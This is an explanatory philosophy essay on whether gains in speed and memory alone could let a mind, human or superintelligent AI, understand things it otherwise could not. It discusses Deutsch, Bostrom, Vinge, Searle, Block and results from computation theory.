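# Quantitative and qualitative differences in understanding: can more speed and memory let a mind grasp something new?

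## The question: what could speed and memory add to understanding?

Two minds differ quantitatively when they think in the same way but one works faster or can hold more. They differ qualitatively when one can form thoughts, rules or concepts that the other cannot. Someone who adds a column of figures twice as fast as a colleague has a quantitative advantage, while someone who has the idea of a negative number has a qualitative advantage over a creature that could never acquire it. Philosophers have compared the two kinds of advantage since at least the seventeenth century, and they still disagree about whether gaining only speed and memory could let a mind understand something it previously could not.

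The answer matters for forecasts about superintelligence, meaning AI systems that would far exceed the best human minds at most kinds of thinking. Many forecasters expect such systems to know things that humans cannot. If the systems only think faster and remember more, a person with enough time and paper might be able to follow all of their reasoning. If enough speed and memory give them new concepts, or if they think in a foreign way from the start, humans might never understand some of what they know. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people are already "universal explainers", able to understand any explanation that any being can understand. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that the human mind is subject to "cognitive closure", meaning that its construction prevents it from forming the concepts that some problems need.

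### Knowing, verifying and understanding

Understanding here means grasping why something is so and being able to use that in new cases. For example, Pythagoras's theorem states that the square on the longest side of a right-angled triangle has the same area as the squares on the other two sides together. A pupil can know this because a teacher said so. A pupil or a computer can verify it by checking that each line of a written proof follows from the lines before, without necessarily seeing why the theorem holds. A pupil who understands the theorem can explain what the right angle contributes and what happens to the areas when the angle opens wider.

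The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts knowledge with understanding through everyday examples. A person can learn that it is raining by opening her eyes, even if she knows almost nothing else about rain. Understanding usually takes more effort and involves connections. To understand why the coffee spilled, a person has to link the spill to the knee that knocked the table. Aristotle's word *episteme*, commonly translated as "knowledge", is close to this sense of understanding. On Jonathan Lear's reading, a person with *episteme* grasps both a thing and its cause. Robert Nozick added that understanding places a thing in a network of possibilities, which show how it would connect with things that never happened. That is a good reason to test understanding on new cases, since someone who has only memorised an answer can use it only for the original question.

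The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little. The article also gives two cases that point in opposite directions on whether understanding requires truth. Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who believes that an arsonist burnt down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. He does not understand why the house burnt, however coherent his story is. Catherine Elgin points out that Copernicus's theory was a major advance in understanding over Ptolemy's, even though it falsely had the Earth moving round the sun in a circle. Kepler's theory, which used ellipses, was a further advance.

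If Elgin is right that understanding comes in degrees, it matters what extra speed or memory would do. Nobody doubts that more time can deepen a mind's existing grasp of a subject, but people disagree about whether more time or memory could let a mind grasp a subject it didn't understand at all.

A mind's feeling that it has understood something is weak evidence that it has. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions conspiracy theorists, whose poor explanations give them a strong feeling that everything makes sense.

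Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued against most epistemologists that understanding is a kind of knowledge. His view is compatible with the distinction above, because a person can still know that a theorem is true without having the further knowledge that would constitute understanding. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, challenge the definition more directly. They deny that grasping or making novel predictions is a reasonable condition even for understanding a thing to the highest conceivable extent. Their conditions include accuracy, intelligibility and truth. Performance on new cases is still useful for comparing minds, because an experimenter can observe it.

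Philosophers also disagree about whether one mind can pass its understanding to another. A listener can gain knowledge just by trusting a reliable expert. Pritchard and Alison Hills hold that the listener cannot gain understanding this way, because the listener has to do the grasping. Others reject this. If Pritchard and Hills are right, an honest superintelligence could tell people many truths and still leave them understanding very few.

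### Three senses of "cannot"

The claim that a superintelligence would know things humans cannot know can mean different things, depending on the sense of "cannot". Multiplying two 20-digit numbers illustrates the different senses.

Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit multiplications, which produce twenty rows of figures, and then a long addition. Most people cannot do this unaided because they forget the early rows before they reach the late ones. With pencil and paper, they finish in under an hour using the same method. The paper stores the rows without adding any new idea about numbers.

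If each number instead has a billion digits, the school method takes a billion billion small multiplications, and a person doing one every second would need more than 30 billion years, over twice the age of the universe. A person with tools cannot do this *in practice*, meaning within the time and memory available, even though every step is as easy as before. Working faster raises this limit, and so does using a better method. Computers routinely multiply numbers of this size, partly because mathematicians have found procedures that need far fewer steps.

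Lacking the concept of multiplication is a different sort of failure. A being whose mind could never form the concept cannot multiply *in principle*, meaning that no amount of time or memory would let it. Paper would not help, because the being would have no use for the rows of a written multiplication. A child who has not yet learnt to multiply also lacks the concept, but she can still learn it. The two cases are easy to confuse, and many arguments about the limits of minds depend on which one applies.

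A clerk who has drilled the school method will get the right answer even without knowing why the carried digits go where they do. Doing a computation therefore doesn't guarantee understanding it. Even if humans can in principle do every computation, it takes another argument to show that they can understand every explanation.

If "cannot" means "cannot unaided", the claim about superintelligence is trivial, because it is already true of a pocket calculator. If it means "cannot in practice", the claim is plausible and important, and its truth depends on how much time and what tools people have. Deutsch and McGinn contradict each other only if it means "cannot in principle".

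### Working memory, external memory and the universal computer

Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at one moment. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts its size at no more than four or five chunks. A chunk is a familiar unit that can hold a lot of information. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks for someone who sees only digits, but one chunk for someone who sees the year the Second World War ended. Because of this packing, which psychologists call "chunking", an expert and a beginner with equally small stores can have very different amounts in mind.

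External memory is any store of information outside the head, such as paper, notation, files or other people. It is practically unlimited, but someone reading a thousand-page proof still takes in only a few items at a time. A library therefore adds far more to what a person can look up than to what she can consider at once.

A universal computer is a machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory. It reads the program's instructions and carries them out one at a time, so the same machine can do a new job when given a new program. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer except that its memory is limited. A slow universal computer with enough memory can carry out every computation that a fast one can, but it takes longer. If minds are computers of this type, more speed alone never lets a mind carry out a computation that was impossible for it in principle.

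Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, warns against relying on that result. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, he points out that the equivalence assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. He is right that systems that are equal in principle can be vastly unequal in practice. He goes on to infer that only brain-like tissue will ever produce very human-like thought. That is a much bolder claim, and if the obstacle is time, faster hardware is an obvious way around it.

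### Galileo and Locke

Writers compared more thinking with different thinking before computers existed. In the seventeenth century, they used God and the angels as their examples of superior minds.

Galileo took up this question on the first day of his *Dialogue on the Two Chief World Systems* (1632). His spokesman in the book, Salviati, says that understanding can be measured extensively, by the number of truths a mind grasps, or intensively, by how perfectly it grasps a given truth. The human mind is as nothing by the first measure, since even a thousand truths are nothing beside infinitely many, but it does far better by the second. In geometry and arithmetic, Salviati says, people see that a result must be so, and no greater certainty is possible, even for God, who knows infinitely more theorems. Galileo's opponents in the Church took the passage as a claim that the human mind was in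 some ways God's equal.

Salviati concedes that God knows these truths in a better manner. People start from a definition of the circle and reason from one property to the next, while God sees all the properties at once. But Salviati says people come partly closer to God's way of knowing when they have mastered some conclusions so thoroughly that they can run over them very quickly. They then begin to recognize that a theorem is little more than its premises seen together. He is describing something close to chunking, and he treats speed and familiarity as a partial substitute for seeing everything at once.

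Another character, Sagredo, has already given an example that fits the other side. He imagines a man raised in a forest who has never seen more water than he needs to live. Sagredo says this man could never picture fish, oceans or fleets of ships, however lively his imagination, because imagination only recombines what a person has already seen. The moon may likewise hold things that nobody could imagine. The man lacks the experience he needs to form these concepts, and neither quickness nor a good memory would supply it. A trip to the coast would, so his limit is much milder than the one McGinn describes.

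Some sixty years later, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, John Locke considered how a better memory would help. He repeated a report that the mathematician Blaise Pascal, until his health failed, forgot nothing he had done, read or thought since reaching the age of reason. Locke was impressed, but noted that even Pascal had his ideas "only by succession, not all at once". He suggested that some angels may hold all their past knowledge before them together, "as in one Picture", and supposed that this was one way their knowledge exceeds ours.

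Locke could make the comparison because he had already divided the mind's power of retention into two. In the chapter's opening lines, which a blog reposted as *Locke, On Retention* (2012), he separates keeping an idea "actually in view" from memory, the storehouse from which the mind revives ideas it had laid aside. In present-day terms, the first is working memory and the second is long-term memory. Pascal had an enormous long-term memory but an ordinary working memory, and the angels would have an enormous working memory.

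Writing lets anyone store more facts than Pascal could remember, so people can largely make up for a smaller memory with tools. Nobody has found a comparable way to increase the number of things a mind can consider at once. If a difference in quantity ever becomes a difference in quality, it is more likely to come from considering more things at once than from remembering more. Locke says only that the angels' ability to do this would be a great advantage to a thinker. He leaves open whether it would give them ideas that Pascal could not have had.

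### Vinge's fast dog

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the question its modern form. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human's but much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than a higher clock speed. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what more, but as an analogy he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the reader to answer no, but added in brackets that the answer might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. The version in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (1993), includes the analogy but omits the bracketed remark.

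The bracketed remark is worth keeping because it shows that Vinge attributes the dog's limits to its wiring, and thinks speed could still help once the wiring is fixed.

Anyone who agrees that Vinge's fast dog would get nowhere must also agree that speed does not help every mind with every problem. It is much harder to tell from the thought experiment why the dog would get nowhere. Vinge supposes that the limit lies in the dog's wiring, but whether such limits lie in wiring or in something more like capacity is the question in dispute. Besides human circuits, a real dog lacks writing and a stock of discoveries from earlier dogs, and running its brain faster would not enlarge its working memory. A human who grew up alone, without language, might not achieve much in a thousand years either.

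"Rewiring" is also ambiguous. It could mean giving the dog a type of circuit that dogs lack entirely, or giving it much more of the circuitry it already has. If the second were enough to produce human insight, a difference in quantity would have become a difference in quality, and the dog example would support the opposite view.

To conclude that a faster human would also reach a limit on what they could understand, one has to assume that some possible mind differs from ours as ours differs from a dog's. Deutsch can accept everything Vinge says about the dog and still reject that assumption, because he thinks humans have crossed a threshold above which minds no longer differ in kind.

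### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned Vinge's two categories into three. A speed superintelligence does all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a detailed computer copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. Such a copy would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at ten thousand times human speed, and would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a million times.

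A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together perform far better than any present organisation. Bostrom imagines an Earth with a million times today's population. If one scientist of Einstein's rank is born for every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time.

A quality superintelligence, finally, is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom calls the notion murky, since nobody has met such a mind, so he starts with minds that lack some human ability. He argues that human intelligence is superior in quality to that of elephants or chimpanzees, and that raw computing power does not explain the gap, because some large animals probably have more of it in their brains than people do. He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal, so their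 general intelligence does not make up for the deficit. Bostrom infers that some talents need special circuitry, and that there may be talents no human has because we lack the circuits. That inference gives some support to Vinge's guess about the dog, but it shows only that circuits matter for some abilities. Understanding an explanation may not depend on special circuits in the way that perceiving a melody does.

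*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of the book, compares Bostrom's three kinds of advantage to baking. A better baker might bake a cake faster, make more cakes, or make better ones. The guide also suggests that a fast enough single mind could do whatever a comparable group does, without the need to communicate. This would leave two basic kinds of advantage instead of three.

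Bostrom then distinguishes each form's direct reach from its indirect reach. A system's direct reach covers the problems it can solve as it is. Its indirect reach also covers those it could eventually solve by building something better. He argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach too, if it can eventually build some form of superintelligence.

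Bostrom doubts that the three forms of superintelligence have a definite order in direct reach. Speed is best for tasks that take a long series of steps in sequence, and collectives do well when a task splits into parts. He thinks quality superintelligence is the most capable form in "some vague sense", because it could grasp problems that are beyond the other two "for all practical purposes". He expects these problems to have many interlocking parts and steps that nobody can check one at a time. Solving them, he thinks, may require new ways of representing the problem that are too deep or complicated for people to find or use.

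Bostrom qualifies his claim with "for all practical purposes", so it concerns what slower or lesser minds cannot do in practice. He does not say that a speed superintelligence with unlimited time and memory would fail, and at one point he allows that it might succeed where a loose collective could not. Equal indirect reach also does not mean equal understanding. People who build a machine that grasps a theory have extended what their civilisation can achieve, but they may understand the theory no better than before.

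Bostrom returns to working memory in his list of the advantages of digital minds. He writes that larger working memories might let such minds intuitively grasp some complex relationships that people can only handle by plodding calculation. This is the idea behind Locke's angel, applied to digital hardware. Bostrom's passage is his book's most direct statement of how a quantitative advantage could produce a different kind of grasp, though he offers it as a possibility, without evidence.

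### The objection that intelligence is not a ladder

Kelly thinks it is a myth that intelligence forms a ladder, with dogs below humans and superintelligence above, as all these comparisons suggest. He says we have no scientific measure for ranking an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Kelly sees intelligence as a bundle of many abilities, mixed differently in each species and each machine. He expects AI to bring new modes of thinking, just as aircraft brought a new mode of flying, with propellers and fixed wings that no bird has. He would describe these modes as different from human thought rather than smarter.

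Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence as the degree to which a system can use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. They argue that there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so equally reasonable formulas could give the same system very different scores. They call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern and "strange" if they do not. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman ability at some tasks, worse than human ability at others, and both brilliance and silly mistakes within a single subject. So neither a blunder on an easy task nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has great general ability. They also count very limited working memory among the human mind's peculiar weaknesses.

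The objection damages the slogan that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above dogs, because that comparison needs a single scale for both distances. It matters much less to the question about understanding, since one can ask whether a mind is able to form a particular concept without ranking minds at all. If two minds have different strengths, each may even have thoughts that the other lacks, and qualitative differences would then be more common than a single scale suggests.

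Some of Kelly's examples, such as the squirrel's acorns and the search engine's billions of pages, are feats of storage that a person with a notebook or an archive could match in principle. He still lists memorising the web among the "type of thinking we can't do at all", which is true of people without such aids. To show a difference in kind, he would need a case in which a notebook and unlimited time to read it did not help.

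## The argument that human minds can already understand anything

Deutsch made his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had said that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory and that some aspects of reality may likewise be beyond the capacity of human brains. A reader quoted Deutsch's answer in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. If "capacity" means speed and memory, Deutsch wrote, people can make up the shortfall with computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. If it means something that no machine could supply, he argued, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

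Put together from the book and his later essays and interviews, the argument runs as follows:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, as accurately as anyone likes, if it has enough time and memory.
2. Explaining is a physical process that happens in brains, so it is a computation too.
3. Humans have made the "jump to universality" in explanation. They can create and understand any explanation that any being can understand.
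4. Any other mind can therefore exceed a human one only in speed, memory and acquired knowledge. People can extend their speed and memory with machines, and they can learn the knowledge.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gave a much shorter version of the argument. He was responding to the worry that humans might be like insects to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can think about anything a person can. All thinking is computation, he wrote, and any universal computer can emulate any other. He concluded that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. This version leaves out the jump to universality, and much of the dispute is about whether the argument works without that step.

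### What the jump to universality is

In Deutsch's sense, a system jumps to universality when a modest improvement removes every limit on what it can do within some domain. One of his examples is writing. In a script with one sign per word, scribes have to invent a new sign for each new word. Once the signs stand for sounds, a few dozen letters can spell every word in the language, including words that nobody has coined yet. More letters might make spelling neater, but they wouldn't let anyone write more words. If human minds have passed the same point for explanations, a faster or larger mind could explain more in a day, but people could eventually reach any explanation it found.

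Deutsch described this ability in more detail to the investor Naval Ravikant (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*. Biological evolution can only make small changes, each of which must leave a living organism. It could produce a pterodactyl's wings because there were already limbs to modify. It could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because asteroids strike too rarely for any small step towards one to give an advantage. An aeronautical engineer can wonder whether wings should be made of paper and reject the idea without building anything. For Deutsch, being universal means that people can reach any idea and criticise it. His examples show that explanation reaches much further than evolution does, but they don't show that it can reach every idea.

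### The steps about physics

In an essay that the Oxford Martin School posted, Deutsch derives the first step of the argument from the laws of physics. He says a computer can in principle emulate "in arbitrarily fine detail" whatever those laws require objects to do. He adds that this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. He told Naval that the proof holds if quantum theory is true. But he also expects physicists to replace quantum theory one day, and its replacement could in principle allow processes that no computer can simulate, though nobody has found one so far.

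The second step fails if minds are not physical. John Horgan's *Is Science Infinite?*, in Scientific American, describes a meeting where several speakers doubted that minds are physical. Rees can accept everything Deutsch says about physics and still disagree with him, because it applies to apes as much as to people.

Deutsch more or less agrees about the apes. In the 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel got him to explain the argument in two parts, one about the brain's hardware and one about its software. Deutsch said that a fully human intellect could run on an ape's brain, and he guessed that the ape's smaller memory would be enough. He added that installing it would take intricate changes to the neurons, and that the experiment would be highly immoral because it would create a person with deficient hardware.

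If he is right, an ape has nearly the right hardware and still can't understand quantum theory. Universal hardware therefore doesn't guarantee understanding, and the difference between people and apes must lie mostly in the programs their brains run. The argument from computing can't show that the human program is good enough to understand every explanation. That conclusion rests entirely on the claim that humans have made the jump to universality.

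### Can a limit of quantity act as a limit of kind?

Kelly's point that no real computer has unlimited memory applies to human brains too. One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* concluded, "There's no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity." The commenter argued that a mind with limited memory can hold theories only up to a certain size, so a limit on quantity is also a limit on quality. Computer scientists have proved similar limits for machines with a fixed amount of memory.

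Another commenter replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. Deutsch made the same point to Patel about speed, saying that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that technology to speed up their own thinking. He also insisted on separating limits of time and memory from limits on the types of computation a machine can do. For example, no computer could simulate the whole universe, but only because it would run out of memory and time. If the universe holds a finite amount of matter, that sets a limit too, but a superintelligence would face the same one.

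This reply works well for storage but much less well for working memory, which paper doesn't enlarge. Enlarging working memory would require adding to the brain itself. Deutsch has such additions in mind, but Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily.

A commenter in the same thread accepted that a person might gradually merge with better hardware and end up understanding anything. But he said this future person couldn't explain it to his present self, any more than he could explain to his kindergarten self what group theory means for semiconductors. This would not trouble Deutsch, who counts anything that can create explanations as a person. But the point matters a lot for forecasts about superintelligence, because the people who first meet such a system will probably have the same brains people have now.

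More memory would also not help if the human mind has fixed ways of representing the world, such as the built-in categories that Immanuel Kant described or the innate grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed. Deutsch answered a similar objection, about a person born without the circuits for love, by telling Patel that those circuits are just neurons that exchange signals and respond to chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace them. The same reasoning would apply to Bostrom's example of people who can't recognise a tune. Even on Deutsch's account, though, the person lacks the ability until somebody fits the device.

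The computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives the example of four-dimensional objects. People can't visualise them, but they have found ways to represent them, predict their properties and manipulate them in thought, and this gets easier with practice. General learning got round a built-in limit in this case, but one success doesn't show whether it can get round all such limits.

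### The Chinese room

A human with enough paper might run a superintelligence's program without understanding the theory it produces, just as a clerk can multiply correctly without understanding the school method. The best-known argument on this point is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the characters it prescribes. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. Searle has done everything a computer running the rules as a program would do, and he still doesn't understand any Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program handles symbols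 only by their shape, and shape doesn't determine meaning.

The most popular reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, just as a whole brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the lookups in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds, one that speaks English and one that speaks Chinese, and that the first has no access to what the second understands.

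Other critics proposed connecting the program to cameras and limbs, to link its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle thought this would only bring more symbols into the room. Still others suggested having the program simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle replied that he could run the same simulation by operating a huge network of water pipes, with a valve for every connection in that brain, and neither he nor the pipes would understand anything.

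Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that Searle's intuition about the Chinese room went wrong because the room is so slow. In 1990 they imagined a man waving a magnet in a dark room. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the moving magnet makes such waves, but the room stays dark. This is because the man waves the magnet far too slowly to make visible ones, so the darkness doesn't show that light is something other than electromagnetic waves. Symbol handling might likewise produce understanding only at great speed and scale. If so, a difference in quantity would produce understanding where there was none, though the analogy shows only that this could happen.

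The outcome of this debate hardly matters for Deutsch's argument, because all sides agree that the man in the room, working from his rulebook, does not understand Chinese. Searle holds that nothing in the room does, while his critics hold that the whole system or a second mind does. On either view, a human who ran a superintelligence's program by hand would gain no understanding from doing so.

### Block's lookup table

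The philosopher Ned Block described an even simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers store every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. It would pass for human in any test of that length. Block held that the machine has no intelligence, and that any intelligence in its answers is the programmers'.

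Block's machine has enormous memory and speed, and nothing else. If the judge could choose between a thousand sensible remarks at each of thirty turns, the lookup table would need 10^90 entries, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Some philosophers object that intuitions about an impossible machine are worthless. Block replied that the machine only had to be conceivable, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence means nothing more than giving good answers. Anyone who accepts his example must accept that understanding depends partly on how a mind arrives at its answers.

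It also shows a weakness in testing understanding with new cases. The machine has stored every conversation of an hour or less, so a judge would have to talk to it for more than an hour to expose it. A real system could never store that much, so it has to use rules far smaller than the set of cases they cover. This is some reason to think that a real system that can handle a wide range of new questions is doing more than looking up answers. Deutsch agrees with Block about behaviour, and says in the book that getting better at pretending to think is not a step towards thinking.

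### Simulating a superintelligence by hand

Bostrom mentions in a note to *Superintelligence* that humans can, in a sense, solve every problem that a computer can, because a person could carry out the computer's steps one at a time. Suppose a woman does this with a superintelligent program that is working out a new theory of physics. If the computer performs a million billion steps a second and she performs one, she will need over thirty million years to reproduce a single second of its work. With enough time and paper, she would end up with the theory written on the last sheets of a very large stack, but it is unclear who, if anyone, would understand it.

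Working through the simulation gives her no reason to understand the theory. At each step she read a symbol, looked up a rule, wrote a symbol and moved on, which is all that Searle did in his room. Mathematicians have designed universal machines with fewer than thirty rules, and if following the rules were enough for understanding, a device that simple would understand everything. The simulated mind may understand the theory, and she could then write it a question and work through the steps that produce its reply, but she would be learning from it as a pupil, very slowly. Her chance of learning the theory from the last sheets is the same as if the computer had printed them for her.

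Einstein's use of a pencil differs from the woman's case, although Deutsch cites it in support of his view. He quotes Einstein as saying, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." As a commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out, Einstein took the important results from the paper back into his head, where he could reason further with them. The woman can't do that with the contents of her sheets unless she can grasp what they mean.

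A second commenter makes the same distinction with the Ackermann function, a three-line rule that turns two whole numbers into a third. Each level of the rule repeats the operation of the level below, so addition leads to multiplication, then to powers, then to towers of powers. For the inputs 4 and 2 the result already has 19,729 digits, and for 5 and 5 nobody could write it out. The commenter says he could compute it with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. Someone who sees why the function grows so fast understands something important about it without computing any large value.

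Deutsch himself separates understanding from computing. He told Patel that even if the laws of physics included a function that no computer could evaluate, physicists could write it down as f(x) and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but could still understand the law. That is a good point, but it makes the short 2019 argument harder to defend. If people can understand what they can't compute, the two abilities are different, and being universal at one doesn't guarantee being universal at the other.

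### A proof about machines and a conjecture about people

Deutsch doesn't claim to have proved that people are universal explainers. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what it is. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he writes "My guess is" before saying that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He allows that there could be levels of universality below that of a universal explainer, but he tentatively assumes there aren't, because he knows of no plausible argument that there are.

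Hall asks whether there is a level of learning ability, like universality in computing, above which a mind can keep improving without limit, and whether humans have reached it. On the negative side, every other animal that learns hits a ceiling, and human children learn in set phases, after which their understanding of the world mostly settles. Any learner also needs a bias towards some kinds of hypothesis. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, so a learner quick enough to be useful may never be fully general. On the positive side, humans have almost the same genes as chimpanzees, yet technology lets them live all over the planet, and Hall thinks a difference in kind is needed to explain this. Science also contains many ideas that were no use to our ancestors, such as the theory of universal computers.

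Hall finds the scientific community the most persuasive example of universality. Its members forget and die, but he sees no upper bound on what the community can learn in the long run. He suspects that an average person falls just short of universality, and he repeats the common view that Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people could not have seen however long they took. If he is right, a civilisation might be able to understand everything even though most of its members could not. That is a much weaker claim than Deutsch's, which is that every person can understand everything.

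Patel challenged Deutsch on this, citing a national survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could all learn quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes. Deutsch accepted that brain damage can put a task out of reach, but argued that a quarter of the population is far too many for that to be the explanation, so the cause must be culture and interest. He gave the example of relatives who were forced to migrate and quickly learnt languages they had never wanted to speak.

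Patel countered that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some unknown feature that affects how adults treat them as children. Patel's argument is stronger, because an unknown cause can explain away any result. But the twin studies don't refute Deutsch. They show that differences in test scores are stable, and a stable low score doesn't prove that someone could never learn a given theory.

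History poses a similar problem for Deutsch. If people have been universal explainers for hundreds of thousands of years, why did almost nothing change for most of that time? Deutsch answers that people used their creativity to copy their elders, which takes creativity because nobody can imitate complex behaviour without guessing its purpose. He argues that cultures survived by suppressing every other use of creativity, to the point that adults feared anything new. This could be true, but it is very hard to check, and a critic could say that the same record shows minds that weren't yet universal.

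Deutsch told Patel that no experiment would count against the conjecture, because it is a philosophical theory. He asks instead for an explanation of why some problem is beyond people, as good as the proofs that no procedure can decide every mathematical statement. He thinks that vague appeals to human limits explain nothing, because anyone could make them about anything. It is reasonable to demand such an explanation from Rees, who offers a possibility and no mechanism. But the lack of a mechanism doesn't make the possibility supernatural, since quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees and is still ordinary physics.

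Deutsch also tends to qualify his claims. "I think nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery," he told Horgan, who quotes him in Scientific American. If something did stay a mystery, he could say it wasn't worth understanding.

People can't name a thought that they are unable to think, but another mind could provide evidence that such thoughts exist. Suppose a machine uses a theory to make correct predictions in one new case after another, and tries to teach the theory to able people who have tools and years to spare. If they keep failing to learn it, Deutsch can say that they need more time, but each failure would make that less believable. He does accept similar evidence that a mind is general. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that a future GPT-8 might solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist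 David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch would find that convincing evidence of general intelligence. If one such success can show that a machine is a general explainer, a long run of failures should be some evidence that people are not.

### Which "cannot" the argument rules out

If every step holds, people can *in principle* understand any explanation, and McGinn is wrong. But the conclusion assumes unlimited time and memory, and for some explanations it may also assume additions to the brain. It doesn't establish what people can understand unaided or in practice. Deutsch is well aware of the practical limit, and reminded Patel that two people have time for only so many conversations before they die. A superintelligence might one day rely on a theory that takes ten thousand years to learn with a present-day brain. Deutsch could be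 right that people are able to understand it in principle, even though nobody alive today would live long enough to learn it.

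## Theory of computation: what more time and more memory can do

Deutsch's argument starts from a universal computer with all the time and memory it needs, which no real computer or brain has. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have proved how some limits on time and memory restrict what a computer can do. Their theorems show exactly when a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind, at least for machines.

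Most of the theorems concern yes-or-no problems, in which a machine reads a string of symbols and has to decide whether the string belongs to a certain set. Computer scientists call such a set a "language". A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects every other string.

### Counting with a fixed number of states

One example of a formal language is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The simplest machine we could test on this language is a finite automaton. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) defines a finite automaton as a machine with a fixed, finite set of internal states. It starts in one state, reads the string one symbol at a time, and after each symbol looks up which state to enter next. It accepts the string if it finishes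 in an accepting state. Its only memory is its current state.

Suppose the automaton has 100 states. There are 101 strings of zero to 100 a's, so at least two of them must leave it in the same state. Say these are the strings of 37 and 62 a's. If 37 b's follow each, the automaton reads the same symbols from the same state, so it accepts both strings or rejects both. But only the first belongs to the language, so one result is wrong. The same reasoning applies to any number of states, k, because at least two of k + 1 different strings of a's must leave the automaton in the same state.

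More states help up to a point. The automaton needs more than 1,000 states to be right about every count up to 1,000, and ten on/off switches provide 1,024. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, and so roughly doubles the largest count the machine can handle. But no fixed number of switches covers every count.

A machine with a stack does better. A stack is memory that works like a pile of plates, where the machine can add or remove only the top plate. The machine adds a plate for every a, removes one for every b, and accepts the string if the plates run out exactly when the string ends. The same few instructions work for every count, as long as there are enough plates. If the stack can hold only 1,000 plates, the machine fails at 1,001, as an automaton might. But the machine then needs only more plates, while the automaton needs a new and longer table of rules. More memory lets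 a machine handle more cases, while the way the memory is organised affects which rule it can follow.

The way memory is organised matters even when it is unlimited. A machine with one stack can't recognise strings of a's, then b's, then c's, with equal numbers of each, because checking the b's erases the record of the a's that it needs to check the c's. Adding a second stack makes it a universal computer. However, the psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi point out in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that a Turing machine, the standard model of a universal computer, can't solve any more problems if it has two memory tapes or a two-dimensional one.

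Cantlon and Piantadosi put more weight on a theorem about machines whose memory grows with the length of the input, n. If the memory grows more slowly than log(log(n)), the machine can't recognise anything that a finite automaton can't. Above that threshold, machines can recognise new languages. The threshold is very low, since log(log(n)) is only about five for an input of a billion symbols. They conclude that a small increase in memory can produce a qualitatively different ability.

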